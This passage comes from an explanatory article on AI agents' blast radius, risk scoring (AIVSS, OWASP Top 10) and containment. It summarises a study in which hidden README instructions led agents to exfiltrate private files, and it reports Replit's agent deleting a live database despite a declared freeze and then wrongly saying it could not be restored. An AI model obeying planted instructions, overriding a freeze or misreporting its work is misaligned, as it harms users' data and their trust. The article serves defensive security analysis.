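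Clinton says that this expanded the blast radius, though only to a code change that might contain a log line. If the other agent was already reading Slack, the blast radius as defined here hadn't changed. The team had left an arrow out of its diagram, and the upgrade had made the agent more likely to use that path. Clinton's guide also promotes Anthropic's products, but it draws a sound lesson, that teams should limit what an agent can access rather than rely on a belief about what today's model can do.

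Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on trust and authorisation in AI agents, combine scope with other kinds of harm differently. They score each action that an agent proposes on three scales. One is the confidentiality of the data, and another is how hard the action would be to undo. The third is "cascade impact scope", which they describe as the action's blast radius within the dependency graph, a map of which systems rely on which. An action that affects only one user's session scores low, and one that could change settings for the whole system scores high. The risk of the action is the highest of the three scores:

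R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

They deliberately leave out likelihood and call the measure "strictly impact-oriented". The agent may act only if a separate trust score divided by R is above a threshold.

Taking the maximum stops a narrow scope from hiding a serious harm. For example, reading one patient's psychiatric notes might score 0.9 for confidentiality and 0.1 on the other two scales. The maximum is 0.9, but multiplying the scores would give 0.009. However, an action scoring 0.9 on all three scales also gets 0.9, although it is plainly worse. The maximum therefore works better for deciding whether to allow one action than for ranking a list of findings.

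### A third factor, or part of severity?

Security teams sometimes rate findings by frequency, severity and blast radius, and multiply all three. This counts blast radius twice if severity means the total harm from one occurrence, because that total already includes the damage to every system reached. Expected loss is then frequency times severity, and blast radius helps determine severity.

A team can split severity into parts. When every record costs about the same to lose, the loss from one occurrence is the number of records exposed multiplied by the cost per record, so the expected loss is frequency × records × cost per record. Multiplying the whole loss by the blast radius again would be a mistake, because the number of records already accounts for it.

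The table compares the risk that a hidden instruction hijacks the support agent with the risk that employees email a customer list to the wrong address. It uses an assumed cost of $1 per exposed record.

| | Hijacked agent | Misdirected list |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 0.02 | 4 |
| Records exposed each time | 2,050,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss each time | $2,050,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $41,000 | $80,000 |
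| Expected loss × records | 84 billion | 1.6 billion |

The misdirected list is about twice as large a problem by expected loss, but counting the records a second time makes the hijacked agent look more than 50 times as large. The company may still have good reason to fix the agent first, because a $2 million loss could be much harder to survive than several small ones. It should state that reason openly rather than rely on a formula that exaggerates the gap.

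The mistake is easy to see here because "dollar-records" is a meaningless unit, but scales from 1 to 5 have no units to check. A hijacked agent with frequency 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a misdirected list with frequency 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If the team adds a blast radius column that repeats the severity numbers, the scores become 25 and 18, and the hijacked agent now ranks first. Multiplying such numbers was already doubtful, as Krisper argued, and the extra column gives large but rare events even more weight.

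Multiplying a CVSS score by blast radius causes a milder version of the same problem, because version 4.0 already includes harm to other systems. The overlap is only partial if the score is the vendor's base score, but a customer that has adjusted that part of the score for its own network doesn't need a separate multiplier.

The same loss can also appear in two rows of a risk list. Suppose one row is "attacker hijacks the support agent" and another is "thief copies the main database". If the agent can reach the database, the first event becomes more severe and the second more frequent, so adding the two rows counts the same loss twice. Taipale and Lainio's formula gives the same total whether losses are added up by the component that fails or by the thing that is harmed, so a team should pick one of these groupings.

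Adding up by component also has a flaw, though a smaller one. Taipale and Lainio multiply each component's blast radius by the probability that an attacker takes it over, then add the results. This counts anything that several components can reach once for each of them. If the agent and an engineer's laptop can both reach the main database, and each has a 10% chance of being taken over this year, the sum gives the database a 20% chance of exposure. If the takeovers are independent, the true chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. With a 50% chance each, the sum gives 100% and the true figure is 75%. The sum is never too low, and it is close to the true figure when the chances are small.

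Blast radius still deserves its own column because it helps with decisions that a single severity figure doesn't. It is a property of the component rather than the flaw, so forty findings about the support agent can share one calculation, which also covers flaws that nobody has found yet. It points to a remedy too, since removing the deploy right cuts the agent's reach by almost 98% even if prompt injection remains unsolved.

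A smaller blast radius can also be worth having when it doesn't lower the expected loss. According to AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?*, a service with n cells will have n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact. For example, if a service with a million customers fails once a year on average, splitting it into ten cells that each fail once a year results in ten failures a year, each affecting 100,000 customers. Either way, the total is a million customer outages a year.

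But bad years are much less severe with ten cells. If failures are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the standard deviation falls from 1,000,000 customer outages a year to √10 × 100,000, or about 316,000. The chance that one fault takes down the whole service also becomes very small, provided that the cells are separate. A faulty update sent to all ten at once would remove the benefit. In Taipale and Lainio's model, dividing services among more master keys likewise leaves the expected harm from key theft unchanged if each key is as likely to be stolen as the single one was.

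AWS adds that cells should recover faster, and that they should fail less often because they are small enough to test fully. If so, the expected loss would also fall, but the guide gives no measurements.

### What a count of records leaves out

Record counts such as 2.05 million are easy to compare, but they give every record equal weight. Suppose the 50,000 support records include medical complaints and would cost the company $20 each to lose, while the 2 million others are only email addresses and would cost $0.40 each. Losing the support records would cost $1 million, and losing the email addresses would cost $800,000. Removing the deploy right cuts the number of reachable records by almost 98%, but the potential loss by only 44%. The blast radius formula can account for this if its weights are in dollars instead of records.

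The count also leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. If the agent deletes 2 million records and the company has a good backup, it may lose a day. If the agent sends 50,000 records to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure. Muruaga gives each agent one limit for its total blast radius and a separate limit for irreversible effects, so an agent could have wide access and still have to stop after a single irreversible action.

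Reversibility is tricky to score, though. Shi and colleagues measure it by how much it takes to restore the system to its earlier state, which puts sending an email near the top of the scale and reading data near the bottom. Copying the whole customer database therefore rates as almost harmless, because the database itself hasn't changed, and the harm has to be counted in their separate confidentiality score. A count of exposed records can also miss an outage. The agent could use its deploy right to take the whole product offline without exposing a single customer's data.

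Reaching records isn't the same as taking them, either, because copying takes time. If the support agent can copy 100 records a second, the damage depends on how soon somebody stops it:

| Time until somebody stops the agent | Records copied |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6,000 |
| 10 minutes | 60,000 |
| 1 hour | 360,000 |
| 6 hours or more | 2,050,000 |

Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider. The agent would have finished copying on the first day. If an alarm led somebody to cut the agent off within ten minutes, it would have copied about 3% of the data it can reach. Two agents with the same blast radius can therefore differ greatly in how much damage they are likely to do.

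Responding quickly helps much less against deletion, because a single command can wipe a whole database in seconds. By the time anyone sees the alarm, the backup may be the only copy left.

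## Why an AI agent's blast radius is large, and what reduces it

An AI agent can usually do far more than its task requires. Its effective authority is everything it can do, including through inherited credentials and other systems that act on its output. The small firm's mail agent only has to answer messages about invoices, but its token opens the whole mailbox. Somebody who hijacked the agent could request a password reset from the firm's web host, have the agent forward the link, and take over the website, even though the firm's owner never decided to give the agent control of it.

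### Where the extra authority comes from

Many agents run with the permissions of the person who started them. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop needs access to only one project folder, but it can often open every file the programmer can, including saved passwords and keys to other systems.

Other agents have permissions that the person instructing them lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written jointly by six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. A dishonest employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

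Agents also hold tokens that stay valid for months, because a program that works overnight can't stop to ask for a password. A thief who copies such a token can use it from another computer. The danger grows when several agents share one token. It also grows when a system checks an agent's rights only at start-up, because the agent may keep a right after it is withdrawn.

Some agents save notes for later sessions or share a store of notes with other agents. A hidden instruction that gets into those notes can take effect weeks later, in an agent that never saw the original message. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, a research survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, lists writable memory among the ways an attacker can plant a lasting back door.

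Agents can reach more systems by working through other agents. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents have come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the purchasing agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The activity looks normal in the logs because it comes from a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time. The scenario is invented, but such paths exist in real companies. Clinton's incident-response agent, for example, asked another agent for a code fix.

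Trusted software can also carry out what an agent writes. Suppose an agent can't run anything on a server but can save files to a folder there, and a nightly job runs every script in that folder as administrator. By saving a script there, the agent can do whatever the administrator can. The reachability calculation includes this path only if someone has added an arrow for it to the graph. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and checking its output before anything executes it.

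### Speed, persistence and many copies of one model

An agent can send hundreds of requests while a member of staff is still reading the first alert. It can also keep trying after a person would have given up, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face break-in.

Companies also run many copies of the same agent. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of obeying a certain hostile message, and an attacker sends it to all of them. On average one copy will obey, but the spread around that average depends on how far the copies fail together. If n is the number of copies, p is the chance that each obeys and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number that obey is

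n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the copies fail independently, ρ is 0, the standard deviation is about 1, and the chance that five or more obey is about 0.3%. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 3.3. If the copies always behave alike, ρ is 1 and the chance that all 100 obey is 1%.

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they read different material and their output varies at random. But they share a model and usually the same instructions, so a message that works on one will probably work on many. AWS's cells limit damage only if they fail separately, so 100 copies of one model limit damage less than 100 separate cells would.

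Checks are also less effective when the agent and its reviewer share the same weaknesses. The agencies recommend having a second agent review new tasks before the first one acts. If the first agent obeys 10% of hostile instructions and the reviewer misses 10%, then 1% get past both, provided their errors are independent. If both run on the same model and miss the same instructions, 10% get through.

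### Instructions hidden in a README

Most software projects come with a README, a text file that explains how to install them. An agent that sets up software reads this file and follows its steps. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those steps steals data.

The researchers took 500 READMEs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and added an instruction to send a private file elsewhere. The instruction was worded as a direct command, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team or an appeal to company policy. It appeared either in the README or on a page up to five links away. The main agent was Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to files, a command line and the internet. An attack counted as successful only if the private file reached an outside server that the researchers ran.

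The attack succeeded up to 85% of the time. The programming language and the instruction's position in the file made little difference. Direct commands worked better than suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. The type of action also mattered a great deal. When the instruction was in the README itself, the agent uploaded the file through an application in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one. Seven trials is a small sample, but emailing succeeded only once or twice in seven at every link depth.

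The researchers then gave 150 of the READMEs to each of four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, in a simulation that included functions that would leak data. The models called one of these functions in 46% to 79% of cases, so changing supplier doesn't remove the weakness. These averages don't show whether the same READMEs misled different models, and a company would need to know that before using one model to check another.

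Kao and colleagues also compared four complete agent systems. All four tried to carry out the hidden instruction, but only Anthropic's could complete it. OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent, found the private file and ran the correct command to copy it to the attacker's server. The command failed because OpenDevin runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that blocks outgoing connections.

The researchers call this "a capability gap, not a security gap", because the model was as likely to obey as the others. But the missing capability still protected the file's owner. Although the sandbox didn't change how often the model obeyed, it prevented all harm from this attack. It wouldn't have protected files inside the sandbox from a command to delete them.

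The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may obey less often. Blocking a connection works the same way with any model.

### Salesloft Drift: hundreds of organisations through one supplier

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website. Customers connect it to their systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each connection uses OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password.

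Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert to clients. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Google's threat intelligence team, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, some of which may have lost nothing.

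In the reported attack, the attackers had the chat agent's tokens and could use its permissions without tricking or using its model, so no improvement to the model would have stopped them.

The attack extended beyond Salesforce. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, any of which could give access to other systems. In Google Workspace, they could open only the mailboxes specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company. Google says this was a very small number of accounts.

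Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel the tokens, but nobody could take back the stolen data. Customers could still limit later harm by replacing every password and key in it, as Google's team urged.

The two companies stopped the theft on 20 August, 12 days after the first known export, by cancelling Drift's Salesforce tokens. The stolen tokens had apparently stayed valid for at least five weeks before that export, because the break-in at Salesloft ended in June. The response was still incomplete on 28 August, when Google's team confirmed that the attackers had also taken email tokens and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

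### Replit: a live database deleted in seconds

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from a user's plain-language description. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. The agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had already declared a freeze on all changes.

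There was no attacker. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The agent could reach the real records because development and live use shared a database. The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and no software enforced it. Lemkin wrote that Replit offered no way to enforce one, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him saying that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

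The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the deleted database, but he found the next day that the restore function worked. Replit later confirmed that the data had come back from a backup, according to SFist (2025). However, Replit warns that a restore also discards later edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent, as quoted by The Stack, a technology news site.

The deletion took seconds, leaving no time to stop the agent. A faster response could still have shortened the day or so that Lemkin spent believing his data was gone. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

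The two incidents call for different remedies. Backups were enough for Lemkin, but they would not have helped Drift's customers, whose data was copied rather than lost. Short-lived tokens might have protected those customers, but they would not have protected Lemkin, because Replit's agent was using access it was supposed to have.

Some errors affect very few people but can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user's own backups wouldn't have helped, because the person harmed was someone else.

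### Taking away one of three abilities

The agencies' general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. This limits severity, but it also rules out much of the work that companies want agents to do. The agencies list dozens of further precautions but don't estimate how much any of them helps.

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, offered a simpler test. It asks whether an agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta", and an attacker can make an agent with all three leak the data. Removing the untrusted content lowers the frequency of attacks, removing the private data lowers the reach, and removing the ability to send information out lowers the severity of a successful attack, as OpenDevin's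 sandbox did.

Meta turned a similar idea into its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it can access private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers payments and deletions as well as leaks.

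The rule makes agents much less useful. The mail agent has to read strangers' messages, see the firm's invoices and send replies, so the rule doesn't let it work alone. The owner could split the job between one agent that reads mail and writes summaries and another that sends replies without reading the mail, but a hidden instruction could survive in a summary and reach the second agent. A hidden instruction can also pass from one session to another through shared memory, which defeats the rule's one-session limit.

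Willison also objected to treating every pair as safe. An agent that reads untrusted pages and can change things may do harm without access to private data, for example by defacing a public website. The rule targets prompt injection, so it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as Replit's agent deleting the database without any untrustworthy input.

### Credentials and sandboxes

A narrow credential limits reach, as it did for the Workspace mailboxes. A short-lived credential makes successful theft less frequent, because a stolen token may expire before the thief uses it. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, issuing credentials for a single job, and checking permission at every request.

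Narrow permissions require somebody to work out what each task needs, and the agent will stop whenever that person leaves out a permission it needs. Some services also offer only broad permissions. Short token lifetimes can fail to limit an attack because OAuth often pairs a short-lived token with a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new ones. The Hacker News reports that the Drift attackers stole refresh tokens too. An agent hijacked in the middle of a job also still holds a valid credential, however soon it expires.

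Sandboxes limit what an agent can reach by hiding files and systems that the task doesn't need. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe several layers of containment, including a sandbox around the program, file and network restrictions, and caps on requests and spending. They point out that a strong sandbox can make an agent more useful. For example, OpenAI's Codex coding tool can run without asking permission at each step because its sandbox limits the damage. But every restriction also removes something the agent might need, and they consider the main difficulty to be finding the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its work.

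Replit's remedy was to sandbox the data by giving each application a development database separate from the live one. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that this change was in beta testing soon after the deletion. The separation inconveniences people who are changing an application quickly. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called it "a little annoying", and another suggested connecting the live application to the development database, which would undo the protection. Replit's documentation also warns that an application may use a different database if its settings contain a saved connection to one, so the protection can fail by accident.

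### Allowlists, rate limits and spending limits

A network allowlist lists the addresses an agent may contact and blocks the rest. It lowers the severity of a hijacking by making theft harder, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to obey the attacker. The agent also loses access to the open web and to any software source that isn't on the list.

A list of approved addresses fails if an attacker can receive data through one of them. Some of the README instructions told the agent to upload the file to an online drive, which a company may well have approved for ordinary work. The agencies warn that lists also go out of date, leaving access in place that nobody needs.

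Rate limits lower severity by giving people time to respond. If the company limits its support agent to 100 records a minute instead of 100 a second, and somebody stops it after ten minutes, the agent will have copied 1,000 records instead of 60,000. The limit also slows large legitimate jobs, so exporting all 50,000 support records would take more than eight hours.

A rate limit is much weaker without an alarm. At 100 records a minute, an intruder could copy about 1.7 million records in 12 days, which is how long the Drift attackers had. If the limit applies to each agent separately, 100 hijacked copies could take 10,000 records a minute. A limit on the number of requests doesn't help when one request deletes everything.

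Spending limits similarly reduce the financial damage an agent can do. Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days. He said he didn't mind, but an agent stuck in a loop could run up a similar bill without doing anything useful. A cap would limit that loss, but it could also stop a useful job halfway.

### Approval and backups

Requiring a person's approval makes harmful actions less frequent, but it takes staff time, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning. Huang and Zhou call the usual failure "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. They recommend automatically blocking dangerous actions, automatically allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. They sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could undo it.

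Deciding which actions need approval is harder than it sounds. Removing a name from a gym's waiting list looks trivial, but the assistant couldn't reverse it. The agencies say that the system's designers or operators should make this decision, not the agent. The approver should also see the actual command, because an agent's description of it can be wrong, as Lemkin found when he asked about restoring his data.

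Even an attentive reviewer may miss an attack. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people to review three READMEs each for unclear writing, and none identified the hidden instructions in them as suspicious. People checking for security problems would probably do better.

Backups lower the severity of deletion and tampering, but not of disclosure. They take up storage and, as Replit's warning shows, restoring one can discard good work along with the damage. Backups need a credential that the agent doesn't hold, so that it can't delete them too. Somebody should also practise restoring them without the agent's help, because untested backups may fail.

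### What the measures would save

The support agent from the previous section shows how much these differences matter. Hidden instructions hijack it 0.02 times a year, it can reach 2.05 million records, and each exposed record costs $1. The table uses two catch rates for a filter that looks for hidden instructions, both from Kao and colleagues' test of GPT-4o as a detector. GPT-4o flagged 90% of READMEs that contained the instruction, but only 30% of those that linked to it. The rates for email could be quite different.

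| Change | Hijackings a year | Average records exposed | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 2,050,000 | $41,000 |
| Backups | 0.02 | 2,050,000 | $41,000 |
| Filter that catches 30% | 0.014 | 2,050,000 | $28,700 |
| Reviewer who stops 90% of malicious deployments | 0.02 | 250,000 | $5,000 |
| Filter that catches 90% | 0.002 | 2,050,000 | $4,100 |
| No right to deploy | 0.02 | 50,000 | $1,000 |

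Removing the right to deploy reduces the loss the most. It is also the most dependable measure because it cuts the loss by the same proportion whatever the true number of hijackings. The filter is less dependable because an attacker can weaken it by putting the instruction behind a link. Backups do not reduce the loss here because the table covers only exposure.

Without that right, a staff member has to publish the corrections to the help pages. If that takes two hours a week at $50 an hour, it costs $5,200 a year, against a saving of $40,000. If the build system can issue a token that can only publish help pages, using one would save almost as much without the extra work.

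## Scoring systems for findings about AI agents

Removing the support agent's permission to deploy cut its expected loss by almost 98%, but a vendor's CVSS base score for a flaw in that agent would not change. Few teams have time to estimate a loss for every finding, so several groups have built scores that take an agent's abilities into account.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free security guidance, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Aviv and colleagues used it to score threats to shopping agents. Ken Huang, one of the project's leaders, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

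### How AIVSS works

AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for features of the agent that could make the harm worse. An assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of a database |
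| Language | The agent takes only structured input | Plain-language requests directly drive its actions |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
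| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can take on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | It works within a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | It can change its own tools or control flow, or write and run code |

Half a point means that the feature is present but limited. For example, an agent that acts alone only in a sandbox gets 0.5 for autonomy. Two formulas then give the score:

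uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. OWASP sets the threat multiplier at 0.97 and the mitigation factor at 1.00 unless the assessor has evidence for other values. The severity bands are the same as in CVSS.

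In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker slowly changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives wrong answers. The attack is difficult and does little harm, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. The factor total is 6.5, with full points for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, and half a point for autonomy. With the default settings:

uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

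AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.1

The finding's rating rises from Low to High, although this assistant has no tools. Most of the increase comes from features that almost any chatbot with a memory has.

OWASP's arithmetic is correct, but one of its inputs is doubtful. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the attack changes the assistant's goal. Its scoring guide gives only half a point to an agent that can change its own prompts or settings. With half a point, the score is 6.7, or Medium.

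When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than focusing on a patch. That is sensible for prompt injection, which has no complete patch. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC-based decision tree for agents that would turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions about what to fix. Version 0.8 links to the draft but doesn't include a tree.

### What changed from version 0.5

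In 2025, OWASP published version 0.5, which used a simpler formula. It averaged the CVSS score and the factor total, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier:

AIVSS = (CVSS + factor total) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor total because it considered the flaw and the agent around it equally important. But this meant that a low factor total could lower a severe flaw's score. For example, a malicious software library that takes over the agent's whole computer as soon as the agent starts had a CVSS score of 9.3. Its factor total was only 1.0, so its AIVSS score was 5.0, or Medium.

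| Worked example | CVSS | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes an agent misuse its coding tools | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Booby-trapped library | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Insider plants false data in an agent's memory | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Attacker slowly changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

In version 0.8, the agent's features can only raise the score. OWASP argues that a flaw exposing a database is worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a simple reporting tool. OWASP doesn't say why it dropped the average, but the library example gives a good reason to.

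The new formula creates a different problem by pushing nearly every score toward the top of the scale. With the default settings, a factor total of 8 gives a score of 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS. Even a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 then scores 7.8, and one with a CVSS score of 6.0 scores 9.1. The ratings of OWASP's ten worked examples went from four High, five Medium and one Low in version 0.5 to seven Critical and three High in version 0.8.

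OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority. This suits the limited precision of the scores, but it means AIVSS can't rank those seven Critical examples against each other.

### Two findings ranked three ways

Suppose a company has two findings. The first concerns an assistant that summarises documents in a sandbox with no network connection or credentials. A flaw in the program that opens the files lets anyone with an account run their own code in the sandbox and read the documents there. The flaw's CVSS score is 8.7 because the attacker gets full control of the flawed component.

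The other finding is a flaw in the help-desk software that lets any customer with an account add a line to a staff note. The vendor counts this as a small loss of integrity and scores it 5.3. But the support agent treats staff notes as instructions, and it can still deploy code to the production server.

The assistant gets half a point each for autonomy, language, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, for a total of 2.5. The support agent gets full points for autonomy, tools, language and non-determinism, and half a point each for context, opacity, persistence and identity, for a total of 6. For the expected loss, suppose attackers exploit the assistant's flaw twice a year and reach 1,000 records each time, and exploit the support agent's flaw 0.02 times a year and reach 2.05 million records each time. Each record costs $1, as before.

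| | Assistant | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 8.7 (High) | 5.3 (Medium) |
| AIVSS, if the sandbox earns no credit | 9.0 (Critical) | 8.0 (High) |
| AIVSS, if the sandbox is a partial defence | 7.5 (High) | 8.0 (High) |
| AIVSS, if the sandbox is a strong defence | 6.0 (Medium) | 8.0 (High) |
| Expected loss a year | $2,000 | $41,000 |

CVSS ranks the assistant first because the vendor's base score measures harm to the flawed component. The help-desk vendor can't know that one customer has connected an agent that follows instructions in staff notes.

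The AIVSS ranking of the two findings depends on how much credit the assessor gives the sandbox. The assistant comes first with no credit, the two tie with partial credit because both are High, and the support agent comes first with full credit. Going from no credit to full credit lowers the assistant's score by three points, more than all the support agent's risky features add to its score. OWASP's default is no credit, so an assessor who keeps the default would fix the assistant first.

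The support agent's flaw has about 20 times the expected loss of the assistant's flaw. Attackers exploit the assistant's flaw 100 times as often, but each successful attack on the support agent exposes 2,050 times as many records. Although these figures are invented, the support agent's flaw still ranks first unless attackers exploit it less than about once in 1,000 years.

Suppose the company removes the support agent's right to deploy. The agent's expected loss falls to $1,000, less than the assistant's. Its tools score falls from 1 to 0.5, but its AIVSS score drops only from 8.0 to 7.8, so a team that tracked only AIVSS would hardly notice its most effective fix.

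### Does AIVSS measure frequency or reach?

AIVSS barely measures frequency. The threat multiplier comes closest, but it depends only on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, so a flaw attackers used once gets the same 1.00 as one they use every day. The multiplier also applies only to the uplift. Going from theoretical to attacked raises the score for the support agent's flaw from 6.7 to 8.1, but it raises the score for the misused coding tools, which start from a CVSS score of 9.4, only from 9.7 to 9.9.

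OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can reuse, and because AI tools can quickly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. Both are good reasons to expect more attacks, but attackers have left most easily exploited software flaws alone, so a demonstration that an attack works is weak evidence that attackers use it often.

The non-determinism factor can give a less frequent failure a higher score. An agent that obeys every hostile message is predictable and could score 0, while one that obeys 1% of them at random could score 1.

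The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a rating for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past an AI model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating scores severity and likelihood separately before adding them, so a reader can see which one produced a high total. It bases likelihood on how easy a jailbreak is to find and use, not on a count of attacks.

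AIVSS can count reach twice, though this usually has little effect on the score. OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they answer the CVSS questions about harm to other systems. Assessors then score tools, identity and multi-agent links, which describe much of the same reach. In the coding-tools example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and also earns full points for all three factors. But the CVSS score is already 9.4, so the three factors add less than 0.2. The overlap matters more when the CVSS score is lower, because the factors can then add more.

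The larger weakness is that AIVSS doesn't measure how much an agent can reach. Two agents with broad tools both get a full point, even if one can reach 50,000 records and the other 2 million. Tools are also one factor in ten, so they count no more than the agent's use of natural language. A team using AIVSS should record each agent's blast radius separately.

### How OWASP ranked its 2026 Top 10

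OWASP also publishes the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, which ranks kinds of risk rather than individual findings. Hundreds of practitioners voted on the earlier editions. In the 2026 edition, votes counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The project's leaders gave the data less weight because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement.

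SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with the project, gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning that a system has more permissions, functions or autonomy than it needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, meaning runaway use of computing resources or money
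7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The rankings by votes and by incidents differed most clearly for prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection kept first place although the databases contain few incidents of it. Misinformation rose two places because it ranked near the top by incidents, although voters had put it near the bottom. The two rankings were consistent for excessive agency, which rose to third.

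OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block these attacks that few succeed. That is plausible, but the records would look much the same if attackers rarely tried, or if victims didn't recognise or report the attacks. Counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones would help distinguish these explanations.

The incident data also measures only how often people record an event. A thousand harmless wrong answers would count for more than one theft that closed a company, unless voters corrected for severity. A company can use the list to decide what to look for, but not to decide which of its own findings to fix first.

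OWASP covers systems that use tools and act on their own in a separate Agentic Top 10. It based that list largely on the ten AIVSS risk categories and warns against treating the list as independent support for AIVSS.

### Adversa's rating of whole agents

Some vendors rate agents instead of findings. Adversa, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published ratings of 100 agents in June 2026. It has an interest in persuading buyers that agents are poorly defended. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, describe three measures:

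- attack surface, or how easily an attacker could take over the agent, based on ten weighted parts;
- blast radius, based on six factors;
- defence controls, or how well its protections reduce the risk, based on five components.

A chart plots attack surface against defence controls and shows blast radius by the size of each agent's bubble. This divides the agents into four groups:

| Group | Attack surface | Defences | Share of agents |
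|---|---|---|---|
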